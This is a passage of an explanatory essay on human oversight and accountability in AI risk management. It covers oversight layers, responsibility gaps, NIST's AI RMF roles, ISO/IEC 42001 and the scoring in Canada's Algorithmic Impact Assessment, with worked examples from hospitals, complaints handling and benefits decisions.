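# Human involvement and accountability as defining features of AI risk management methods

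## What human oversight and accountability mean, and why risk management asks for both

AI risk management is the work an organisation does to identify the harm an AI system could cause, reduce it, and keep checking once the system is in use. Governments, standards bodies and companies have published many methods, some of which are law and others only advice. An organisation that follows almost any of them must arrange for human oversight and accountability. Human oversight means that people deliberately monitor the AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. Accountability is the duty of an identified person or organisation to explain a decision or outcome and bear the consequences.

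Oversight (whether anyone reviews a system's output) and accountability (whether anyone answers for the result) are separate, but they are easy to confuse because in simple cases one person does both. A doctor who checks a machine's diagnosis and signs the report oversees the machine and will also answer for the report. In a large organisation, the person who reviews the output may have no say over whether the system stays in use, and the person who answers for the system may never see an output.

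### Where people enter the risk management cycle

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "risk" to mean the probability of an event combined with how serious its consequences would be. Organisations usually manage risk in a cycle. *Risk management* (2018), a general guideline from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets out a cycle in which an organisation first decides the scope of the process and its criteria for judging risk. It then identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats the risks, and monitors the results.

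Suppose a hospital is considering buying software to look for bleeding in head scans. Its staff identify what could go wrong, such as a missed bleed or a false alarm that leads to needless treatment. They assess how often each would happen and how bad it would be. They treat the risk, perhaps by having a radiologist also read every scan, using the software only for certain patients, or not buying it. If they buy it, they monitor its errors for as long as they use it and repeat the process when something changes.

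Software can do much of the counting in this cycle. A trial might show that the software misses three bleeds in every hundred, but a person still has to decide whether that is acceptable. NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives, and leaves each organisation to set its own level. NIST also calls for human judgement in choosing what to measure.

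Some risk, called residual risk, remains after the hospital has put its safeguards in place. A person with the authority to accept that risk must do so before the software goes into use. People then review its outputs, stop the system if necessary, and investigate after a failure. The 2026 guidance for companies from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, adds a last step, in which a company remedies the harm or helps others to do so.

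All of this counts as human involvement, which covers any part people play in managing an AI system's risk. Human oversight is a narrower term for monitoring the system and intervening.

### Human oversight and its three layers

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people must monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. Oversight succeeds if it makes harms less likely and less severe. The paper grew out of a 2025 seminar in Germany, and its twenty authors come from fields that include computer science, psychology and law.

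Oversight in this sense must be deliberate. A nurse who happens to notice an odd result helps the patient, but the hospital cannot count on her noticing. For this to be oversight, someone must have given her the task and trained her for it.

An overseer works in a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. Gaube and colleagues list the conditions that must all be met for this loop to work. The relevant information must reach the overseer, who must notice it and interpret it correctly. The overseer must also have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an available action that would help in the time remaining.

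They also argue that one overseer is rarely enough, and divide oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight deals with individual outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases, and compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. Their main medical example is software that flags suspected bleeding on head CT scans, gives a probability score, marks the suspect region and moves urgent scans up the radiologist's list. The radiologist interprets the scan and signs the report.

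| Layer | Who oversees | What they watch, and when | What they have authority to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist reporting the scan | Each output, against the images and the patient's history, throughout the working day | Override or ignore the output; start an urgent clinical escalation |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, clinical safety teams, system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides and incident reports, weekly or monthly and after incidents or updates | Narrow or suspend the software's use; require an update or retraining |
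| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audit findings and reports of harm, at set intervals and after serious incidents | Require retraining; restrict use; impose sanctions; withdraw certification |

Suppose the software mistakes a harmless calcium deposit for a bleed. The radiologist compares the marked region with the patient's earlier scans, corrects the report and logs the discrepancy. This protects that patient, but the software will keep making the same mistake. A senior radiologist or clinical safety officer who sees a cluster of such corrections can determine whether they are due to chance or to drift, a decline in performance as patients, scanners or medical practice change. The hospital's radiology governance committee might then limit the software to certain groups of patients, or the clinical lead might suspend it for the affected conditions and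 report the fault to the vendor. If the fault breaches the terms of the product's regulatory approval, the regulator can withdraw approval.

The scheme is less clear-cut than the table suggests. In the real-time layer, the radiologist is both the user of the software and its overseer. Gaube and colleagues allow this because their layers describe roles and one person can fill several, but it means that nobody else is checking that scan. They also describe compliance oversight as real-time monitoring in one place and as periodic audits in the worked example; the audits seem closer to what regulators do. There is little evidence for the scheme so far. The team filled in its template for four uses of AI (hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and head scans), which helped to show who was supposed to do what, but they did not measure whether the scheme reduced harm.

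Two common terms describe how closely a person is involved in each decision. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person must make or approve each decision before it takes effect. The radiologist is in the loop because no report goes out until she signs it.

In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or correct it. For example, an automated insulin pump can adjust the dose while the patient watches the glucose readings and can override the dose or switch the automation off.

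Both arrangements are open to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Gaube and colleagues list it among the risks of real-time oversight of head scans, along with time pressure and fatigue from frequent false alerts. Managers can make automation bias worse by setting productivity targets that reward quick acceptance.

One reason to require oversight, even from fallible people, is that they may catch errors the machine misses. The radiologist knows things about the patient that the software may never receive, and she can recognise the after-effects of surgery, which are a known cause of error in such software. Another reason is that some choices involve values. If a department sets the alarm to go off more readily, it will miss fewer bleeds but flag more healthy patients, and no measurement can settle whether that trade-off is worth making. Oversight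 also gives the people affected someone to appeal to, who can consider reasons that nobody thought to include in the software's inputs.

These are reasons to expect a benefit, but they don't show that one occurs. Gaube and colleagues, drawing on earlier experiments with human reviewers, say that overseers can miss errors and introduce errors and biases of their own. Doctors who rely on the software also get less practice at reading scans, so over the years the hospital may lose the expertise that made its oversight useful.

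### Accountability, causal responsibility and liability

The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, one of its principles for AI, distinguishes between accountability, responsibility and liability, terms that are nearly interchangeable in everyday speech. Responsibility can refer to a causal link between an actor and an outcome. Liability refers to the adverse legal consequences of what someone did or failed to do. Accountability is the expectation that people and organisations will make sure their AI systems work properly, and will be able to show this and explain their decisions. After a bad outcome, it also implies acting to get a better one next time.

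Causal responsibility, liability and accountability can fall on different people. Suppose the scan-reading software misses a bleed because the hospital has installed a new scanner, whose images differ from those in the software's training data. The technicians who installed the scanner are part of the cause. A court might find the hospital or the vendor liable and order it to pay damages. The accountable person could be the clinical lead who approved the software and now has to tell the hospital's board why nobody tested it again after the scanner changed, even if she caused none of the harm herself. Cooper, Moss and colleagues (2022) explain in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that an organisation or a law may designate people as accountable because of their rank, their ability to explain what happened or their ability to pay. Distinguishing accountability from liability is also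 useful in practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people who ask only who must pay compensation overlook much of what is useful in the idea of responsibility.

The political scientist Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability more strictly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, auditor or superior. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These need not be formal penalties, and the forum need not impose them itself; an ombudsman who can only embarrass an agency still counts. But if no consequences are possible, Bovens regards the exercise as merely providing information.

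This rules out some things that are often mistaken for accountability. A company that publishes a long safety report is transparent, but it isn't accountable if nobody has the standing to question it. Bovens treats accountability as one of several forms of control, since a manager can direct people's conduct with orders or money without anyone having to justify anything. Oversight can likewise involve control without accountability. When the radiologist overrides the software, she controls it, but accountability begins only when someone entitled to ask requires her or another person to justify what happened.

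Bovens wrote about accountability in the institutions of the European Union. Cooper and colleagues apply his account to machine learning and draw four questions from it: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. Inside an organisation, the answer to "who" is often a risk owner, the named person responsible for deciding how a given risk is treated and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO has a clause on assigning roles, authorities, responsibilities and accountabilities. It makes sense to assign them together, because a risk owner who can neither fund a fix nor halt the system lacks the authority the role requires.

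Many large organisations, especially banks, divide these duties using the three lines model. The people who run an activity manage its day-to-day risks. Separate risk and compliance staff check and challenge their work, and internal auditors check both groups. In the hospital, the radiology department would run the software, the risk staff would question the department's figures, and the auditors would check whether that questioning was serious.

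### Why an organisation should name someone in advance

Two arguments, one from the philosophy of technology and one from political theory, suggest that if people leave oversight and accountability until something goes wrong, they will often fail to find out who was at fault.

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with the condition that a person can fairly be held responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. This works well for ordinary machines, because the manufacturer specifies how the machine will behave and the operator who uses it on those terms takes over control and responsibility. For example, someone who burns a house down while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

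A machine that keeps learning after delivery upsets this division. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, estimates how difficult each stretch was, and uses this information to steer. It falls into a hole, though the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle collected the data behind its decision after it had landed. Nobody had enough control over the machine's action to deserve the blame, and Matthias calls this the responsibility gap.

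The natural reply is to have a human expert work beside the machine and take responsibility. Matthias objects to this in a footnote about software that looks for lung cancer cells in places without an experienced pathologist. He writes that if an expert could check every such machine, nobody would need the machine. This claim is too broad, since a hospital with plenty of radiologists may still want software that puts the urgent scans first. His objection is stronger when the buyer's whole purpose is to save the expert's time.

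The gap also concerns deserved blame, and accountability as Bovens defines it can exist without that. A clinical lead can take on the duty of explaining the software's failures to a board that could dismiss her, even though she could not have predicted any one of them. She did control whether the hospital used software that fails unpredictably, and with what safeguards. Matthias allows for something similar when he grants that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a self-adjusting lift without a proper warning of its dangers.

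The opposite difficulty arises when many people each have a little control. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996 and, as Cooper and colleagues recount, counted many hands as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were the excuse that bugs are unavoidable, the habit of blaming the computer, and the software industry's practice of owning its products while disclaiming liability for them. In the case of the scan-reading software, the developers, the people who labelled the training scans, the hospital's IT staff, the committee that approved the purchase and the radiologist on duty can each blame the others.

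Thompson returned to the problem decades later in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), arguing that investigators give up too soon on holding individuals responsible. Thompson rejects the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have" because everyone in the organisation could use it, and then nobody would be responsible. An oil executive can be responsible for an accident on a drilling rig without foreseeing the exact blunder, if she should have known that crews under pressure to finish quickly are likely to neglect safety. Even so, Thompson concedes that the damage from a spill or a bank failure can exceed the total for which the individuals involved could fairly be held responsible.

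Thompson proposes that an organisation designate particular people in advance to watch over its structure and to change it, or recommend changes, when they see a fault. If they neglect this duty, everyone knows whom to blame for a disaster, even if many people contributed to it. Thompson wants these overseers to be both independent and well informed, but admits that these aims conflict, because the best inside information tends to come from friends among one's colleagues.

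Naming an owner should also help prevent failures. Bovens observes that people who expect a forum to judge them often adjust their conduct beforehand. The owner of the scan-reading software has a reason to ask about the new scanner as soon as it arrives, and if the hospital has given her the authority, she can suspend the software until someone has tested it with the new scanner.

It is hard to say how often AI projects have such an owner. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, report that organisations often define and assign the responsibilities ambiguously. They reviewed 226 tools for governing AI and found that most served designers and developers, while comparatively few served the leaders who would normally approve a system. Only 36.3% came with any evidence that their makers had checked whether the tools were usable or effective.

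### Having one without the other

A hospital can have oversight without accountability. Its radiologists may correct the AI software's false alarms and no patient may be harmed, yet nobody is responsible for deciding whether the hospital should keep using the software. Adding reviewers does not necessarily help. In their hiring example, Gaube and colleagues found that two formally designated overseers could each leave the responsibility to the other.

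Accountability without oversight is also possible. The hospital could let the software sort scans with no human review, while its medical director answers to the board for every result and its insurer pays the claims. This is reasonable for some systems. A self-adjusting lift that sometimes keeps people waiting does not need an attendant, as long as the building's manager has to deal with the complaints. But if the software wrongly sorts a scan showing a bleed in the brain, an explanation afterwards comes too late for the patient, so the case for having someone look at the scan first is much stronger.

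An organisation can also meet both requirements on paper while making a person responsible for preventing harm that they have no power to prevent. Gaube and colleagues warn that this creates an illusion of control, and the researcher Madeleine Elish calls the person who takes the blame in such a case a moral crumple zone. In the head-scan example, the reporting radiologist can override a single result, but only the senior staff can suspend the software. The hospital could therefore blame her for a recurring fault that she could not have stopped.

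## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework: roles first, then measurement

An organisation that decides who has which powers before it starts using a system is less likely to blame people for faults they could not have stopped. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations that build, buy or use AI, and it covers these decisions along with much else. NIST does not inspect or certify the organisations that adopt it.

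NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of the framework, lists 72 numbered outcomes under four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Each outcome describes something that should be true of the organisation, such as that its staff have been trained in AI risk, and the organisation decides how to achieve it. A companion guide, the Playbook, suggests ways to achieve each outcome and questions to answer in writing. NIST says organisations can use as many or as few of these suggestions as they like.

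### The four functions

Under Map, an organisation works out what a system is for, who will use it, whom it could affect and what could go wrong. Staff should then know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead. Under Measure, they test the system before release and regularly while it is in use. Under Manage, they decide which risks to treat first and what money and staff to commit, and they prepare for incidents. Govern covers the policies, roles, training and leadership that the other three functions depend on.

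NIST calls Govern a cross-cutting function because it runs through the other three. One outcome under Measure, for example, is showing that the system's residual risk does not exceed the organisation's risk tolerance. Testers can estimate the risk, but they can't make that comparison until someone in charge has set the tolerance. The people who write oversight procedures under Map likewise follow policies that the organisation adopted under Govern. According to RockCyber's *AI Governance Playbook*, a consultancy's guide for companies that already use AI, a company that skips Govern is measuring things that nobody is responsible for.

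Once the governance structure exists, an organisation can carry out the other functions in whatever order helps, though NIST expects most to start with Map. The organisation should repeat these functions. Govern continues throughout, because a bad test result may show that the wrong person had the power to approve the system.

### Who holds which role

Under Govern 2.1, an organisation writes down who does what in managing AI risk and how those people communicate, clearly enough for all its staff to understand. The obvious format is a list of roles with names beside them, and NIST's *Govern*, a chapter of the Playbook, suggests including the board, senior managers, product managers, purchasing staff and auditors. NIST also suggests managing testing separately from development. Testers might report through the risk department or directly to executives, so that developers can't easily dismiss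 a bad result. The organisation should also be able to state in writing who is ultimately responsible for the AI's decisions, and whether that person knows the system's intended uses and limitations.

Govern 2.2 covers training for the organisation's staff and partners. People who operate a system need different training from the lawyers, compliance staff and auditors who oversee it. NIST suggests that staff formally acknowledge their roles and that the organisation set out where they should raise concerns. The evidence would be course records, signed acknowledgements and a written escalation path.

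Under Govern 2.3, executives take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. They can declare a risk tolerance and give staff below them the money and authority they need to do their jobs. Some organisations appoint an officer with a budget for this. A board could show that it meets this outcome with minutes of its decisions and a written statement of tolerance. But "executive leadership" can mean a whole committee. The Playbook calls for a specific team and individual to be responsible, but an organisation that ignores it could claim to have met Govern 2.3 without naming a risk owner for any particular system.

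Those three provisions are mostly about accountability, while Govern 3.2 is about oversight. Under it, an organisation defines the roles people play in "human-AI configurations", the ways of dividing work between people and an AI system. NIST wants organisations to distinguish the people who oversee a system from those who only use it. In the head-scan example, the radiologist did both, so the hospital would have to record both roles and what each involved.

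NIST's later profile of the framework for generative AI adds five actions under Govern 3.2. *Human Oversight for Generative AI*, a commentary by tagcai for company directors, lawyers and insurers, argues that these additions matter because a general promise of human review offers limited assurance. A generative system can write fluently even when it is wrong, which makes its errors harder for a reviewer to spot.

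### Procedures, approval and the power to switch off

Map 3.4 concerns the proficiency of the people who operate a system. The organisation sets a standard, assesses people against it and documents the results. NIST says operators should understand the system's performance and trustworthiness, so they need to know how often the model is wrong and in what kinds of cases, as well as how to use the software.

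Under Map 3.5, the organisation defines, assesses and documents its processes for human oversight. Assessing a process takes more work than defining it. A manager can write in an afternoon that a supervisor will review doubtful cases, but assessing that review might mean planting known errors among the cases and counting how many the supervisor catches. According to the Playbook's guidance, which myctrl.tools' *MAP 3.5* reproduces, evaluating oversight procedures before deployment is vitally important in high-stakes settings, and attempts to govern oversight will not work without accountability mechanisms such as those in Govern. Here NIST treats human involvement and accountability as dependent on each other, even though an organisation can have one without the other.

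Under Manage 1.1, someone determines whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed. This decision follows the first one, made under Map, and can draw on test results. NIST's *Manage*, the Playbook chapter on this function, advises organisations to weigh the system's risks against its benefits and ask whether AI is the right solution at all, and suggests considering alternatives without AI, including mostly manual methods. The organisation should end up with a dated decision that gives the reasons and names the person who made it.

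Under Manage 1.4, an organisation also records the residual risks to users and to anyone who acquires the system. Manage 1.4 does not specify who must accept those risks, so an organisation that wants to settle this has to do so itself when it assigns responsibilities under Govern.

Manage 2.4 covers replacing, disengaging or deactivating a system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use. The organisation needs a working mechanism for this and people who know it is their job to use it. It would also be wise to have another way of doing the work, because a manager will hesitate to switch off a system if nobody can take over from it. The Playbook asks whether the person who receives complaints that a system no longer meets the organisation's ethical standards has the authority to modify, limit or stop its use. NIST also advises against deleting retired systems indiscriminately,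 because investigators may need them later.

### NIST's doubts about human review

NIST does not assume that adding a person makes a system safer. An appendix to the framework covers the difficulties of human-AI interaction. lmodel's *HumanAiInteractionIssue*, a machine-readable summary of the appendix, lists these issues: people's roles need clear definition, human and institutional biases affect the design of systems, results vary when people work with AI, and information about an AI system is hard to present in a way that people understand.

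In the appendix, NIST warns that in some tasks involving perception, AI can amplify human biases, so that the person and the system together make more biased decisions than either would alone. But a well-organised team of people and AI can also do better than either alone. To find out how good its oversight is, an organisation therefore has to test the model and the reviewer together, under something like normal working conditions, rather than separately.

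The appendix also acknowledges that some systems, such as a model that improves video compression, may need no human oversight. Under Govern 3.2, the Playbook advises organisations to define who will carry out human review. The reading list for Govern 3.2 also covers the main criticisms of such review, including Elish's work on moral crumple zones and an article by Ben Green on the flaws of policies that require human oversight of government algorithms.

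### A worked example

Suppose an energy supplier receives 4,000 complaints a week and buys a model that marks each one as urgent or routine and drafts a reply. A complaints handler must approve every reply, so a human is in the loop for replies. The sorting takes effect immediately, but a manager watches it and can switch it off, which puts a human on the loop for that task. The supplier might assign the work as follows.

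| Step | Responsible person | Evidence kept | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the system (Govern 2.3, Manage 1.1) | Chief operating officer | Risk tolerance; comparison with manual sorting; signed decision | Refuse or cancel the system |
| Test it before launch (Govern 2.1) | Head of testing, who reports to the risk department | Results on past complaints, including the urgent ones it missed | Delay the launch |
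| Train the handlers (Govern 2.2, Map 3.4) | Training manager | Standard of proficiency; each handler's test results | Keep a handler off the system |
| Review each reply (Govern 3.2, Map 3.5) | Complaints handler | Edited and rejected drafts | Reject a draft; mark a complaint as urgent |
| Check the sorting each week (Map 3.5, Manage 2.4) | Complaints manager, as risk owner | Sample results; corrections; repeat complaints | Switch off the sorting and return to manual work |

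The weekly check could still miss nearly all of the model's serious errors. Suppose 40 of each week's 4,000 complaints are urgent, perhaps because a customer who depends on medical equipment has lost power, and the model wrongly marks two of the 40 as routine. The manager checks a random sample of 200 complaints, or one in twenty. On average, her sample will include one of these errors every ten weeks, by which time the model will have misfiled twenty urgent complaints. In most weeks, her report will show no serious errors.

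She would find more of them by searching the routine complaints for words such as "oxygen" or for customers who have written twice. If the supplier had assessed the check before launch, as Map 3.5 suggests, by planting a few urgent complaints among the routine ones, it would probably have noticed the problem, which documentation alone would not have revealed.

The supplier also has to decide how much the handler should answer for. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) includes a test for state employees who review AI-assisted work. Before releasing the work, they should be able to say, "If this is wrong, it's on me". Oregon links its review requirements to Govern 2.1 and asks for more detailed safeguards for higher-risk uses. It accepts review by sampling for repetitive processes, such as using AI to read text from scanned documents.

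Oregon's test makes one person both the overseer and the accountable party. That is reasonable for a reply that the handler had time to read and the knowledge to correct. It would be unfair to hold her accountable for missing an urgent complaint that the model had placed where she would not see it, or for errors she made because her manager expected a reply every thirty seconds. In the table, the complaints manager is therefore the risk owner for sorting complaints, and the chief operating officer is accountable for the decision to buy the system.

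The company that sells the model may complicate matters further by changing it without the energy supplier's knowledge. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. Its bulletin that November, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still listed the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users among the matters to clarify. Meanwhile, the energy supplier would have to settle these responsibilities in its contract, perhaps by requiring notice of any change to the model and access to records after an incident.

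### ISO/IEC 42001 and what a certificate shows

NIST's framework doesn't offer a certificate that the energy supplier could show its customers. The supplier could instead seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. RockCyber recommends it to companies that want a certifiable standard in addition to NIST's framework.

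ISO/IEC 42001 is stricter about roles than the NIST framework. Top management must assign responsibilities and authorities for the relevant roles and communicate them within the organisation. Someone must be responsible for ensuring that the management system meets the standard and for reporting on its performance to top management. Designated managers must approve the plan for treating AI risks and accept the residual risk, which fills the gap that NIST leaves in Manage 1.4. The organisation must conduct internal audits and have top management review the system at planned intervals.

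An outside certification body, not ISO, audits the organisation and, if satisfied, certifies that its management system meets the standard within a stated scope. The certificate gives a customer some evidence that the organisation has assigned roles and that an outsider has looked at how they operate.

The certificate does not show that a particular model is accurate or that the people who review its output catch its errors. The energy supplier could hold a valid certificate while its weekly check missed nineteen of every twenty misfiled complaints. Customers should also check the certificate's scope, because a certificate for one department does not cover a model in another.

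### Whether an organisation can comply on paper alone

The main objection to a voluntary framework is that an organisation can meet it by producing documents and changing nothing else. The framework's wording gives this objection some support, since fifteen of the eighteen outcomes under Map involve documentation, including the two on operators and oversight. A consultant could write most of the necessary documents without meeting anyone who uses the system. Because NIST does not check how organisations apply the framework, a company could also adopt a handful of outcomes and tell its customers that it follows the framework.

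Other outcomes are harder to meet this way. Manage 2.4 includes mechanisms that are "in place and applied", and under Measure an organisation is supposed to show that its system can fail safely. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a guide from the US privacy group EPIC, interprets Manage as urging companies both to document key activities and to devote resources to an accountability structure. But the organisation still judges for itself whether it has done enough.

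Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, who based their list of roles partly on NIST's, provide some evidence on this problem in their review of tools for responsible AI. They found a shortage of tools for leaders and comparatively few for the early stage at which an organisation asks whether AI is worth using. Most tools dealt with collecting data, building models and testing them. An executive who takes responsibility under Govern 2.3 therefore has less practical help than the engineers whose work she must judge.

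Kuehnert and colleagues counted even hypothetical case studies as evidence that someone had checked a tool, so their figure of about a third may overstate how many tools anyone has tried in practice. They warn that unvalidated tools may create a false sense of assurance. Their review covered only publicly available tools, so companies may have better ones of their own, and it didn't measure how many companies comply on paper alone. But the finding suggests that an organisation could assign every role, give everyone a checklist and still have little reason to believe that the checklists work.

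Defenders of the framework can reply that even dull documents make later scrutiny possible. If the energy supplier fails a customer who depends on medical equipment, an investigator can find out who approved the model, what the tests showed and whether anyone had warned the complaints manager. Without a record, everyone involved could say the decision was someone else's, which is the problem of many hands. In the Playbook, NIST advises organisations to store documentation where staff can retrieve it quickly during an incident. It also suggests that people put their contact details on their work, which may make them feel more ownership of it.

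This reply is right about what records can do, but records only help if someone uses them. They give what Bovens calls a forum something to question, but they do not create the forum. A supplier that keeps records still has little accountability if no regulator, court or board will ever ask to see them.

A policy stating that the complaints manager may switch off the model is weak evidence that she has that power in practice. A record of when she last did so, how long the change to manual sorting took and who objected would show that she does. Similarly, for Manage 1.1, a file containing a few rejected proposals is better evidence of real decisions than one in which executives approved everything.

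### The revision of late 2026

NIST planned from the start to revise the framework. It promised a formal review no later than 2028 and said that the first digit of the version number would change only for major revisions. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House tasked NIST with removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework, according to a note in NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023).

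That instruction could unintentionally affect human oversight, because Govern 3.2 belongs to a category on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. The wording of Govern 3.2 mentions none of these, so NIST could move it to another category without changing what organisations have to do.

On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the framework's successor, SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term the agency also used in its November bulletin on incidents. The announcement's illustration still shows Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Version 1.0 remains the latest finished edition while NIST collects comments, and the agency plans to update the Playbook after revising the framework.

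## Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment: a risk score that decides how much human involvement is needed

NIST lets each organisation decide how closely people should supervise an AI system, whereas Canada's federal departments must use a questionnaire to determine this. Their answers produce a score that places the system at one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision.

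The rules are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The secretariat supports the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees government spending and administration. The directive took effect in April 2019, and departments had a year to comply. It applies to software that makes administrative decisions (those that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests) or related assessments. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it also applies when the software only assists an officer who makes the final decision, so departments must still complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment in those cases.

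The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme is responsible for completing the assessment and carrying out the resulting duties, unless the head of the department names someone else. This official answers for the system whether or not anyone reviews its individual decisions. If a department ignores the directive, the Treasury Board can take any measure that Canada's Financial Administration Act allows, so the official has to answer to what Bovens calls a forum.

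### How departments calculate the score

The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, so that the published results match the system the department built.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Examples of what the questions cover |
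|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating; whether the programme serves disadvantaged groups |
| System | 9 | 17 | Who developed it; who is accountable for it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether it is hard to explain; whether it keeps learning in use |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The kind of decision, such as immigration or social assistance |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, health and income; whether they are reversible |
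| Data | 16 | 55 | Use of personal information; number of sources |

The points from these six areas add up to the raw impact score. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, produce the mitigation score. They cover consultation, data quality, privacy and procedural fairness, which includes keeping an audit trail and giving people a way to challenge a decision.

The department then compares its mitigation score with a threshold of 80% of the maximum, or 61.6 points. If the mitigation score is 62 or more, the department deducts 15% from its raw impact score to get its current score; if it is 61 or less, the current score equals the raw impact score. The department then expresses the current score as a percentage of 169. A result of up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high) and anything above that is Level IV (very high).

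Data can contribute more points to the score than impact, so a system that uses a lot of sensitive data but makes decisions of modest importance could score fairly high. This is partly reasonable, since personal information and combined databases create their own risks. But the total score also determines whether a person must make the final decision, and the seriousness of a mistake seems more relevant to that than the number of databases.

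### What each level requires

The table lists the main duties in the directive's 2023 text. The government amended the directive in June 2025, but the extent of human involvement and the type of peer review still depend on the impact level.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision | The system may decide without direct human involvement | As Level I | A person must decide, and there must be specific points at which people intervene | As Level III |
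| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice wherever the service is offered | Notice, plus published documentation about the system | As Level III |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with a check that staff completed them |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head, the department's top civil servant | Treasury Board |

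Levels III and IV require a human in the loop, while Levels I and II let the department use a human on the loop or no reviewer at all. Level IV keeps the same human role in each decision as Level III, but adds a second expert and moves approval from a civil servant to ministers, so the extra protection comes mostly from accountability.

The assessment ties human involvement to a risk level because officers have limited time. If they had to approve every routine decision, they would have less time for difficult ones and might start approving everything. However, the level applies to the whole system, and a system with a moderate impact on most people can still seriously harm a few. The person who makes the final decision may also miss the system's errors.

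Before the 2025 amendments, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed more human involvement at every level. Under this draft, an assistant deputy minister would approve Level I and II systems, and people would do quality assurance on them and be able to override their decisions. At Levels III and IV, people would review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness. Departments would record complaints and overrides and use them to find faults, which is close to what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight.

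### A worked example: disability benefits

Suppose a department wants software to approve or refuse applications for a disability benefit by itself. The department scores 12 points for the project, 8 for the system, 8 for the algorithm, 1 for the type of decision, 30 for impact and 31 for data, which gives a raw impact score of 90. It has consulted its lawyers and keeps an audit trail, but it has published little about its testing, and its mitigation score is 50. This is below the threshold for reducing the raw score, so the current score is also 90, which is 53.3% of the maximum and puts the system at Level III.

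The department can no longer run the system as planned, because an officer must make the final decision on each application and the software can only recommend. Under the 2023 text, the department must also have at least one expert review the system, and it must publish the review or a summary. It must tell applicants about the software, publish documentation on it, train the officers and explain each refusal to the applicant. The deputy head must approve the system before it goes into use.

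Small changes to the answers would remove the officer from the process.

| Version | Raw impact score | Mitigation score | Current score | Percentage | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 90 | 50 | 90 | 53.3% | III |
| Two data answers changed | 82 | 50 | 82 | 48.5% | II |
| More mitigation | 90 | 62 | 76.5 | 45.3% | II |

In the second version, the department takes its data from a single source instead of several and disconnects the software from other IT systems. An earlier version of the tool, used to assess an unemployment benefit system, added four points for each of these risks. If the weights are the same today, removing both would cut the raw impact score to 82. These changes might make the software more secure, but they wouldn't help an applicant it wrongly refused.

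In the third version, the department gains twelve mitigation points, perhaps by publishing its testing process and consulting more people. It can then deduct 13.5 points, which allows the software to refuse applicants without an officer's decision. The deduction treats measures that protect applicants, especially a good appeals process, as interchangeable with many others that may not. A department just below the threshold also has a strong incentive to gain one more point. Any system with a raw impact score from 87 to 99 would drop from Level III to Level II in this way.

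At the top of the scale, the deduction matters less to the person affected. It would move a system with a raw impact score of 130 from Level IV to Level III. The department would then no longer need the Treasury Board's approval, but a person would still have to make the final decision.

The scoring may also be slightly circular. The department must reassess the system before launch, by which time an officer makes the final decision. Partial automation probably earns fewer points than full automation. If so, adding the officer could move a system just inside Level III down to Level II, where the officer would no longer be required.

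### How departments have used the tool

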